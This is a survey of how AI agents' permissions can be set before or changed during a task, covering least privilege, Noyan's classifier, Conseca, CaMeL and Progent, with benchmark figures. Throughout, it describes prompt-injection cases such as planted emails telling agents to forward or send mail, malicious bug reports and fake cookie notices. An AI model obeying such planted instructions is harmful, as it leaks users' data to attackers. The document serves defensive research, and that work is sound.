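# Dynamic permissions for AI agents whose access needs emerge during a task

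## Why an agent's permissions cannot all be listed in advance

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. A user types a request, and the model answers with either text or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model. The call gives a tool name (read a file, send an email) and arguments (which file, which address). The model itself produces only text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the application around the model runs the call or declines to, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

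Access control is applied after an agent requests a tool call and before the call runs. A permission is authority to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading one folder or sending mail to one address. A policy is the set of rules that determines which tool calls may run at a given moment. An agent that has a tool may be permitted to use it only in certain ways, such as using an email tool to write only to colleagues. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere.

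*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the usual rule for program permissions, the principle of least privilege: a program should hold only the permissions its current task requires, so that a mistake or a takeover does limited damage. A developer can list the permissions ordinary software needs by reading its code, but can't do this for an agent, because the agent decides what to do as it works.

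Takeover is a practical worry for agents because they read a great deal of untrusted content, such as emails and web pages that someone other than the user or administrator may have written. This content enters the model's context alongside the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in the content, which is called prompt injection. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants a summary of recent emails about a project, where one of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent is allowed to send mail to any address, that one instruction could be enough to leak the message. Every permission beyond what the task needs adds to what an injected instruction could make the agent do.

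### The log file nobody listed

There is good reason to write a tight list of permissions before the agent starts, but the list may turn out to be wrong. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper written mainly at NVIDIA, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and to fix it.

A sensible starting policy lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. The agent does both and discovers that the crash happens only on the live production system. The evidence is in an error log there, at a path the policy does not cover, so the agent needs read access to it. Granting that access is a widening, which is a policy change that allows some call the policy previously forbade. (A narrowing is a change that allows nothing new.) The agent may need more than one widening, because it cannot tell which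 further code files it has to read, modify or run until it has read the log.

The developer could have foreseen part of this. Someone who has debugged services before would guess that logs might matter, and could have granted access to the whole log directory. But production logs often contain customer data and credentials, and most debugging tasks would never use them. Granting access in advance would expose that data to the agent in every task for the sake of the few that need the logs. The developer still couldn't have listed the code files, because the files the agent needs depend on what the log contains.

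### Where unforeseen needs come from

The debugging agent lacked a fact about the world. Other agents' permissions also cannot all be listed in advance, but for somewhat different reasons, which affect what a remedy has to do.

An agent may need new permissions when its original plan fails. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to pull last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. It calls the address it knows and gets an error because the provider has replaced that address with a new one. A useful agent looks up the current documentation and switches to the new address, but a policy that names only the old one would block the call.

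In other tasks, the agent knows from the start which tools it will use but not all the arguments it will pass to them. One of Xiang and colleagues' examples asks the agent to invite a new colleague to the messaging service Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using details in a message from Bob to Alice. A least-privilege policy would let the agent read Alice's inbox, invite only the person Bob names, and add her only to the channels he lists. Nobody can fill in the name and channels at the outset, because they are in the message.

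Payments raise the same problem. Suppose a fixed rule says that money may go only to a payee whom the user has named in the request. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill that came from a certain email address, the agent finds the payee in the attached invoice, and the rule blocks a payment the user wanted. The same rule can also be too lax. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows any amount because the user named Joe, but the agent may look up the price on a web page where an attacker has planted a larger figure.

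Third, the permissions an agent needs depend on which plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. If both routes give an adequate report, the task does not require the extra permissions that the hosted route uses, even if that route cannot work without them. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that uses only the permissions it already has, and request more only if it finds none.

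Refusing the new access makes the task fail in the case of the retired billing address, but with the hosted service it may just lead the agent to a better method. An approver (the person, rule or model that decides on a request for wider access or a blocked call) that sees only the request "I need to send this dataset to the analysis service" cannot tell which of these results a refusal would have.

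### The argument for changing policies mid-task, and its limits

Xiang and colleagues conclude from their examples that a least-privilege policy has to be able to change. Their reasoning is roughly that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans because their environments change and contain information nobody has at the start. A least-privilege policy is fitted to a particular plan, so it will often block a revised one.

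Xiang and colleagues doubt that planning for contingencies scales to debugging, where each patch changes what the next failure looks like. The first plan could contain branches, such as "if the call fails, look up the documentation", and the first policy could cover every branch. They accept that this helps with a few failures that someone can anticipate. They also see a security risk, because if a signal from the environment selects the branch, an attacker who can fake the signal can select it too.

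A different reply, that the initial permissions could be broader, seems to me harder to dismiss. Granting the whole log directory at the outset would have let the debugging agent finish without any policy change. The argument establishes that a fixed policy will either block some legitimate work or allow more than the task needs, but not that the excess is always dangerous. An agent that works on copies of public data, in an isolated machine with no network connection, can hold every permission at little risk. The risk is greater for an agent with access to a company's mail and bank account. Whether mid-task changes are worth their complications depends on how much harm the surplus permissions could do, which varies a lot between deployments.

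For many tasks, the permissions can be listed in advance. *Trident* (2026), a paper that presents a secure agent design of the same name, grades requests by how much they depend on external content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" has no dependence, because the user has named the action, the recipient and the message, and a program could derive the complete policy from that sentence. A request to help finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about the buffet for this weekend's get-together has partial dependence, because it specifies the sender and the subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" has full dependence, because it specifies only where to look. *Trident* argues that for requests with partial dependence, nobody can determine least privilege before the task starts, because the permissions needed depend on data the agent has not yet read.

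### How common the need is

Most of the available counts come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues that tests agents against prompt injection. Its 97 user tasks cover four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Two groups have sorted these tasks and reached quite different totals.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, find that only 6 of the 97 tasks require dynamic planning. They count a task as requiring it if an agent could not predict the whole sequence of actions from the user's request before making any tool call. An agent asked to "pay the bill in this file", for example, could predict that it will read the file and then send the money. Xiang and colleagues cite the same 6 tasks as the ones that need replanning or a policy update.

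Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the tasks as data-dependent. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with its final response, would solve it whatever the user's data turn out to be. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, since the second call can pass along the result of the first without anyone reading it. Checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one is data-dependent, because the correct sequence includes the calendar call only if an email contains a request. Data-dependent tasks make up about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

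Much of the gap between 6 and 20 probably comes from tasks like the meeting request, where the data determine which of two easily foreseen courses of action the agent takes. Such tasks fail the formal test but hardly require a new plan.

Neither number measures how often a policy would have to change. Paying the bill is Li and colleagues' example of a predictable task, and it is also data-independent by the formal definition, since the agent can pass the payee from the file to the payment tool without reading it. But a policy that names permitted payees cannot include this one in advance. Both counts therefore leave out tasks in which only an argument is missing. They also include tasks that may need no policy change. The meeting request is data-dependent, but a policy that lets the agent create calendar events from the beginning does not have to change to allow it. How often a policy must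 change depends on how specific its rules are. Rules about particular files, payees and addresses need to change mid-task much more often than rules about tools, which seldom do.

AgentDojo is also a collection of short, hand-written exercises, averaging about 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications per task, so its proportions are weak evidence about real workloads. Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications. All of them require dynamic planning by design, so AgentDyn can't show how often real tasks need it, but it does show what happens when an agent's tools are fixed too early. Without attacks or a defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a utility of 53%, meaning it completed the user's task in 53% of test runs. Utility fell to 8% with Tool Filter, a defence in which the model picks the tools it expects to need before starting and loses the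 rest. For two other commercial models, it fell from 52% and 60% to under 2%. Usually, the filter had removed a tool that looked irrelevant to the request but became essential later. These models date from 2024 and 2025. A stronger one might well choose better, but it would still have to choose before reading anything beyond the request.

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the instructions developers write for their own agents, rather than benchmark tasks. The survey covered public AI-agent projects on GitHub that contained an instruction file for coding agents and were created or actively maintained in 2026, excluding inactive, stub and artificially popular projects. In 90% of the projects, the file contained constraints on order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40% used nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only when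 the agent queries an official interface.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that a flat list of allowed tools does not express what developers want, but weaker evidence that they need rules nobody could have foreseen. A rule like "no commits until the tests pass" is written in advance and stays the same, even though what it permits changes as the work proceeds. Fixed rules of this kind, which take account of what has already happened, can meet some of the demand for changing permissions, and a designer would do well to use them first. The percentages also need some caution, because the paper's text does not give the number of projects and developers who write such a file are presumably more particular than most.

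### The same text can carry the need and the attack

For the tasks that remain, the obvious approach is to let the agent request access as it discovers what it needs, but it may discover those needs by reading text that outsiders wrote. The debugging agent requests new files because of something it read in a log, and logs commonly record what outsiders sent to the service. The Slack invitation depends on an email. If the policy can change in response to what the agent reads, whoever wrote that text has some influence over the policy. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox and regard telling benign policy updates from malicious ones as the central research problem.

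One example is a coding agent investigating a bug report so it can propose a patch. One of the report's steps to reproduce the bug downloads a script from the internet and runs it. Honest reports often include steps like this, but so would a report from someone trying to steal the secrets stored on the developer's machine. The request for access would be worded the same way in both cases, and human developers also fall for malicious reports of this kind.

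A blanket rule against following instructions found in content does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues note that most instructions an agent encounters in real use are harmless and many are necessary, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They placed at least one helpful instruction on the path to completing every AgentDyn task. With no attacker present, two filters that try to detect and remove injected instructions cut GPT-4o's utility from 53% to 10% in one case and to zero in the other. Without a defense, though, attack success rates ranged from 12% to 38% across four models. This rate is the share of attacked test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action.

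Context helps to some extent, since an instruction in a site's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review. Zhou and Zhang propose a more principled distinction, between evidence for a choice and authority to widen access. For example, a user may have allowed the agent to send a report to the partner organisation's contact. If a trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, the listing is evidence for a choice the user has already authorised. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, Bob would be a new recipient, and the document has no authority to approve one, however relevant it looks. Restricting the format of the source's answer does not replace this check, because a bare "yes" to the question of whether a draft may leave the company carries very little information and can still release the draft.

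The distinction works when the user has decided enough for the system to know which choices are open. It fails for a request like "do what Jane's email says". The user has authorised whatever the email asks for, and an instruction inserted by an attacker fits that description as well as one Jane wrote. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate the two. The system then has to ask the user, which interrupts the work, and people who face many confirmation requests grow tired of reading them.

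### Four questions for any design

Any scheme for changing permissions during a task has to address these issues, and it helps to ask the same questions about each one. The agent that has just asked to read the production log can serve as an example.

Who decides? The approver might be the developer, a rule that somebody wrote last month, or a second language model.

A decision to grant access is hard for an outsider to influence if it is based on the developer's original request. Relying on the agent's explanation of why it needs a log is riskier, because that explanation may repeat what an attacker wrote.

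Many designs have an outer limit, a set of permissions fixed in advance that no automatic change during a task can exceed. With this limit, a bad decision might expose one service's log but never the payroll database. The limit has to hold for the task as a whole because permissions can add up. Zhou and Zhang point out that if an agent authorized to buy one item passes that authority to two helpers, the user can end up with two items even though each helper stays within its allowance.

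Whoever grants the new permission must also decide how long it lasts. It might cover a single read of the log, last until the bug is fixed, or stay in place for every later task. Revoking it stops future reads of the log but doesn't remove the lines the agent has already copied elsewhere.

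## Setting permissions from the task description before work starts

A system can set an agent's permissions at the start of each task, using only the user's request, and keep them fixed until the task ends. Because the permissions are set before the agent opens any email or web page, instructions planted there cannot change what the agent is allowed to do. Nobody has to approve anything during the task. If the system could predict the agent's needs well enough from the request, there would be little reason to risk changing permissions mid-task.

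*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how well a small model can predict the access a task needs from the request alone. It measured how much access the model can remove and how often it removes too much.

### Noyan's three layers

Noyan's design grants a permission only if all three of its layers allow it. One layer, the role ceiling, limits permissions according to the department the agent works for, and a program looks it up. For example, the ceiling lets an agent read the database if it works for an engineer but not if it works for the legal department.

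The classifier is a model, separate from the agent, that reads the request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The agent does not influence the result.

The prohibition layer removes dangerous combinations of permissions. An injected instruction can make an agent leak private data if the agent can read that data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One of Noyan's three rules therefore removes permission to make web requests from any agent that can also read the database. It exempts the Data and Analytics department, whose analysts fetch outside data for their reports.

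*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses 600 requests to agents at TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments, as its test material. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed. The 15 permissions include reading the code repository, running code, querying the database and emailing someone outside the company. Each corresponds to a credential that the company can issue or withhold. The permissions cover whole tools, not particular files or payees, which should make them easier to predict.

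Even the role ceilings were hard to write correctly. In the first version, plausible requests needed access outside their department's ceiling in 46 cases, partly because the ceilings did not let engineers read email. Noyan revised the ceilings and the company policy, then regenerated the requests, which cut the number to 3.

### One request worked through the thresholds

Noyan sorts the permissions into three risk tiers, with four in Tier 1 (the riskiest), eight in Tier 2 and three in Tier 3. The system grants a permission if the classifier's confidence that the task needs it reaches the tier's threshold. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for Tier 1, 0.6 for Tier 2 and 0.4 for Tier 3, so riskier permissions require more confidence.

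Suppose an analyst writes, "Work out last quarter's refund totals and export them for Thursday's meeting." The request doesn't mention the database, but the totals are there, so the task needs permission to read it and to export a file. The table uses made-up confidence values to show what three of the settings Noyan tried would do.

| Permission | Needed? | Confidence | Thresholds 0.8/0.6/0.4 | Thresholds 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 0.8 for every tier |
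|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database (Tier 1) | Yes | 0.74 | Denied | Granted | Denied |
| Export a file (Tier 2) | Yes | 0.65 | Granted | Granted | Denied |
| Read uploaded files (Tier 3) | No | 0.45 | Granted | Granted | Denied |

Under the recommended thresholds, the agent cannot reach the database, so the task fails or somebody has to step in (under-granting). The agent also gets access to uploaded files it doesn't need (over-granting). Lowering the thresholds lets the task succeed but leaves the unneeded access in place. Setting every threshold to 0.8 removes that access, but also removes both permissions the task needs.

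The classifier's uncertainty is reasonable because it has to predict a plan that the agent has not yet made. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a task's permissions depend on the plan, and the analyst's request does not settle whether the agent should query the database or read an uploaded spreadsheet.

### Results

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with only 355 million parameters. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan measures exposure by weighting each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its tier and adding up the weights, so an agent that holds all fifteen has an exposure of 31. Compared with that agent, the role ceiling alone reduced exposure by 27.9% on average, and adding the classifier brought the reduction to 84.4%. Most companies would probably start with a role ceiling already in place, and the classifier removed 78% of the exposure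 that remained under it.

The RoBERTa-large classifier also denied at least one needed permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, did so in 11%. But Haiku granted at least one unneeded permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the classifier. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for deployment should deny a needed permission in under 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of grants that are correct) of at least 0.90 across the permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings.

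RoBERTa-large's wrong denials have no simple fix. Noyan estimated that using a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide on external email would reduce the share of affected tasks from 21% to 18%. The denials were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no other single rule would help much.

The prohibition layer had no measurable effect, because RoBERTa-large never granted a combination that the rules forbid. Noyan then assumed an attacker had bypassed the classifier and applied the rules directly to the role ceilings. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked legitimate work, including 28 of the 90 Data and Analytics tasks. Every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so a rule against combining uploads with web requests removed web access from every analyst's agent, even if the task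 involved no upload.

Noyan concludes, but has not tested, that these rules should apply while the agent works, blocking a web request only if the agent has already read an upload. The agent's permissions would then change mid-task, though they would only narrow, and under a rule fixed in advance.

### How much the numbers show

The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the analyst's example, the recommended thresholds break the task by removing database access, yet this still counts as removing 3 points of exposure. Correct permissions would have removed only access to the uploaded files, worth 1 point. The classifier scored 84.2% without the role ceiling, and the extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks in which the ceiling removed something the task needed.

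Noyan's other figures imply that even a perfect classifier could remove at most about 86% of exposure. RoBERTa-large left agents with about 4.9 points of exposure per task, of which about 0.5 was surplus, so the tasks needed at least 4.4 points on average. Its score of 84% is therefore close to the maximum, but it wrongly denied access in a fifth of tasks. That denial rate is more useful than the score for deciding whether to deploy the system.

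With only 100 test requests, that rate is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for RoBERTa-large's 21% is about 14% to 30%, so the model very probably misses the 10% target. The interval for Haiku's 11% is about 6% to 19%, so it could pass or fail on a larger sample. The labels also contain errors. When Noyan checked 60 of them and resolved the disagreements, 15% still differed from the corrected answer in at least one permission, so the labels may not be accurate enough to support a target of under 10%. The training and test requests came from the same generator and the same six departments, so performance at a real company could well be worse.

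A bigger problem here is that no agent carried out these tasks, and a model assigned the labels by reading the requests. If an agent would have discovered halfway through that it needed a production log, the label probably omits that need, and missing it doesn't count as an error for the classifier. The 21% is therefore the failure rate only for needs that a reader could infer from the request. The agent would presumably lack something it needs in more than 21% of long tasks.

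### Conseca writes a policy for each request

Noyan's permissions can't be limited to particular recipients, so an agent that may send external email may send it to anybody. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a language model writes finer rules for each request.

The model receives the request, the documentation for the tools and some trusted context, meaning information the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, this context includes the user's name, the date, known email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. After the model writes the policy, ordinary code checks every command against it, so an injected instruction cannot make the checker allow a command that the policy forbids.

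In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only as Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with a subject line containing "urgent". It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can audit. The rules are still a model's guesses about how the work will go, and this policy would block an urgent reply with the subject "Re: server down". When Conseca refuses a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

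Conseca fixes its policy at the start of a task, as Noyan's system does, and then checks each proposed action against it. According to the Conseca paper, the developer's software calls the policy generator "upon a new user request", and a separate function does the checking. The slides for Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference talk also call the context "per-task". Noyan describes Conseca differently, as generating a policy each time the agent tries an action.

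Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the Conseca prototype on 20 office tasks with an agent running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some tasks failed because a policy blocked a step that the task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it.

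The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address. Without a policy, the agent did this even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had more or less asked for it. This test shows that the mechanism works, but a single planted email is weak evidence of how well it would resist attackers who adapt to it. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, offers Conseca as an option, which is off by default according to documentation hosted by Mintlify.

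### CaMeL writes the whole program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, fixes the plan before work starts. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a complete program for the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program includes branches for the situations the planner expects. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step depends on an email or web page, the interpreter gives the content to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address or a yes or no. An injected instruction might corrupt that value, but it cannot add a tool call that the planner did not write.

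As a separate defence against corrupted values, CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its origin and checks a policy before every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case where the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted tag when the program sends a message. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient, so the message would go out even if an attacker had altered the address. A stricter policy would stop the attacker, but it would also block users who want the agent to take an address from an email. The developer must choose which policy the interpreter enforces. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that CaMeL is also slow, because a task may need extra model calls to write the program, rewrite it after errors and process untrusted content.

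Foerster and colleagues tested how well a program written in advance can control an agent that operates a desktop computer, where each step seems to depend on what the screen shows. The programs they wrote using CaMeL averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's simpler tasks, and about half of each program went unused in any given run. They tried 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved when it could look at the screen between steps. The fixed programs solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts, though counting all 62 as solved assumes that something can identify the successful attempt. Still, planning for contingencies seems to work better than Xiang and colleagues expected.

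Their security concern about it was justified, though. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie notices inside advertisements. Because these programs routinely dismiss cookie notices, the agent clicked on the fake and landed on the attacker's site. The attacker hadn't added a new action, but had influenced the target of an existing one.

### What fixing permissions at the start gains and where it fails

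These designs have substantial advantages over asking the agent what it needs. They prevent text that the agent reads during the task from widening its permissions. Noyan adds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not hold, however capable or deceptive it is. Noyan also argues that the classifier need not improve as agents do, because it judges only the request.

The protection depends on the request containing no text from an attacker, and users often paste other people's text into their requests. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has influenced the task description, in which case the role ceiling and the prohibitions must limit the damage. None of the 600 requests contains an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how easily this happens. Systems with several agents have a similar weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a coordinating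 agent that reads injected content and passes it to an email agent, which receives it as part of its trusted request.

Setting permissions from the task description fails mainly when the agent can't tell what access it needs until it reads the data, as with the production log in the debugging example. Noyan describes an agent that seems to need only the issue tracker until it reads a ticket and finds that it must also inspect and run code. Permissions fixed from the request would then be either too narrow or too broad. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede the same limit for a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, and Foerster and colleagues concede it for CaMeL when the sequence of actions comes from untrusted data.

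Noyan argues that even for open-ended tasks, it helps to remove tools the agent plainly won't need, such as posting to Slack while debugging. That is a good reason to compute a starting policy from the request, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the policy turns out to be too strict. Tsai and Bagdasarian list "When should a policy change?" among the unanswered questions in their slides. Progent also writes its first policy from the request, then has a model revise it as the agent learns more.

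## How Progent rewrites a policy as the agent learns more

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks every tool call against a policy and lets a language model rewrite that policy while the agent works. The model writes the first version from the user's request and may propose a new version after each tool call. Before a new version takes effect, ordinary software checks whether it narrows or widens the policy (the paper's term for widening is "expansion"). Progent applies narrower versions immediately, but an approver has to accept wider ones.

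### Rules about tools and their arguments

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, check the length of a list, or match text against a pattern. A rule can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". One rule might allow a payment tool when the recipient is one of three suppliers and the amount is under $500. Another might forbid every call to a tool that deletes databases.

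When the agent tries to call a tool, Progent's enforcement code checks the rules for that tool, starting with the ones that forbid calls and then the ones that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule applies, the code blocks the call, so the agent can't use a tool that the policy leaves out. This check doesn't use a language model.

A blocked call doesn't have to end the task. Depending on the rule, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or send the agent an error message instead of a result. Shi and colleagues normally use the error message, which includes the reason for the refusal, a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, and the user's original request. Repeating the request may help the agent return to the task if an injected instruction has diverted it.

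A rule's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can cap each payment at $500 but not the total of ten payments. It also can't express constraints on order, such as no commits before the tests pass. A policy update could have the same effect if it added permission to commit once the tests had passed, but a model has to propose that change and an approver has to accept it.

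### The to-do email

Shi and colleagues illustrate the system with a task that depends on a to-do email. The first policy, P1, comes from the user's request alone. As the agent works, the updating model proposes P2, which adds tools for Slack and for reading email. P1 blocked those tools, so P2 widens the agent's permissions and needs approval.

P2 does not yet limit who can receive a Slack message. After the next result, the model proposes P3, which limits the recipient to alice. This change only removes permissions, so Progent applies it without asking anybody.

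At the fourth step, an injected instruction leads the agent to try to call the send_email tool. The policy allows the agent to read email but not to send it, so the enforcement code blocks the call. The error message points the agent back to the user's task, which it completes at the fifth step. P4 and P5 allow the same calls as P3.

The model that updates the policy might also have followed the injected instruction and proposed a policy that allowed send_email. Progent would then have classified the proposal as a widening and sent it to the approver.

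### How a solver tells a widening from a narrowing

To make this classification reliable, Shi and colleagues define it in terms of the calls a policy allows, not the wording of its rules. Write P(c) for what happens when the agent requests call c under policy P. If P allows the call, P(c) is c itself, unchanged. Otherwise P(c) is the fallback, such as the error message. The set of calls that P allows is then

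A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }.

A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), including when the two sets are equal. Any other P′ is a widening. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore counts as a widening. If the approver refuses it, the old policy stays in force and none of the ten removals takes effect.

A program can't compare the two sets by trying every call, because there is no end to the possible arguments. Progent turns the comparison into logic instead. For a tool t with arguments v, let Φ(P, t, v) be the statement that none of P's forbidding rules for t matches v and at least one of its allowing rules does. P′ is a narrowing if, for every tool t and all arguments v,

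Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v).

Progent checks this with Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, Z3 looks for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. For the change from P1 to P2, any Slack message is a counterexample, because P1 has no rule that allows one. For the change from P2 to P3, a counterexample would have to be a message to alice that P2 blocks, and P2 doesn't block any. If the model later proposed adding bob, a message to bob would be a counterexample and the change would need approval.

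Because Progent applies a change automatically only after this check, the allowed sets can only shrink or stay the same between approved widenings:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds whatever update the model proposes, because the solver checks only the proposed policy, not the model's reasons for it. It requires every tool call to pass through Progent, which a developer can arrange by building Progent into the agent. An end user can instead route an existing agent's traffic through a Progent proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't cover built-in tools that bypass it.

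### What the updating model sees

Progent splits policy updates between two model calls because the result of a tool call may contain an attacker's text. In the first call, the model receives the available tools, the user's request and the agent's latest tool call, but not its result, and answers yes or no to whether an update might be necessary. The answer should be no if the agent has just sent an email or written a file, because those actions give it no information that changes the access it needs. If the answer is yes, the model also receives the result and the current policy in a second call, and writes the proposed policy.

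This keeps injected text away from the policy when the agent reads something irrelevant. It helps much less with data-dependent tasks. If the user has asked the agent to act on an email, reading that email is a good reason to consider an update, so the model answers yes and then reads the whole email, including anything an attacker put there. Injected text can also influence the yes-or-no decision, because the agent chose the tool call and may have copied the arguments from something it read earlier.

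### Generic policies

People can also write generic policies, which stay fixed during every task. An organisation might use one for its data-protection rules, a developer to restrict a sensitive tool, and a user to protect personal files. Progent checks the generic policy first, and if a rule there allows or forbids the call, that result is final. The model-written policy applies only if no generic rule does. An administrator can rank several generic policies, and a lower-ranked one can't permit what a higher-ranked one forbids.

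A generic policy sets an outer limit only through the calls it explicitly forbids. Shi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the calls allowed by the generic and model-written policies together are a subset of A(P) for the generic policy. This is false under their own definition of A(P). Suppose the generic policy has no rule about Slack. On its own, it would block Slack messages by default, so they are not in its allowed set. When the two policies are combined, Progent passes the call to the model-written policy, which may allow it. A developer who wants a firm outer limit has to write rules forbidding everything beyond it, including any tools added later.

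### Results on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that writes policies. A hand-written generic policy allowed read-only tools that seemed harmless and forbade nothing. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a user who accepts every request. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent, and utility stayed about the same. They left out two attacks that try to make a travel agent favour one legitimate hotel over another, because limits on tool calls can't prevent a bad choice among permitted options.

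They also tested it on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, this time without a generic policy. The attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, using their knowledge of which tools to trust, the rate fell to zero.

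Neither benchmark tests Progent's mid-task policy updates much. ASB tasks take one step on average, according to Li and colleagues, so an update has almost nothing left to affect. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates cut attack success to 2.5%, a drop of 37.4 percentage points, compared with 38.9 for the full system. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the many tasks whose goals are clear from the request, which fits the earlier counts showing that few AgentDojo tasks need replanning.

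The results do hold with other models and agents. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, which already resisted most attacks, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. They also converted AgentDojo's tools to work with widely used agent software, such as LangChain and OpenHands, where attack success was around 1% with Progent.

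*Trident* reports an independent evaluation of Progent, again with every widening approved. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 34.1% to 4.6%, while utility without attacks fell from 82.5% to 76.3%. Attack success with Progent was at most 4.6% for each of the four models tested, but it reached 14.4% on the 20 data-dependent tasks. The average is low in large part because of tasks in which the attacker's text had no legitimate influence on the plan.

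### Four ways to treat a widening

Progent leaves the treatment of widenings to an approver module, which the user or developer configures. Shi and colleagues compared four settings on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Narrowings | Widenings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny all widenings | Applied | Refused | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Approve all widenings | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
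| Human review | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

Approving everything gave higher utility and lower attack success than making no updates. Although every widening gives the agent more power, the narrowings, such as limiting Slack messages to alice, presumably removed more opportunities for attack than the widenings created. Denying all widenings kept the benefit of the narrowings without the added risk, so it had the lowest attack success of the automatic settings.

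The 0% for human review assumes a lot of the reviewer, who also checks the first policy, never grants unrestricted use of a sensitive tool such as send_money, and rejects any widening that adds a malicious address. A reviewer who always recognises the attacker's address will stop attacks that need it. The result shows that Progent gives the reviewer the necessary information, but not that an ordinary user would act on it.

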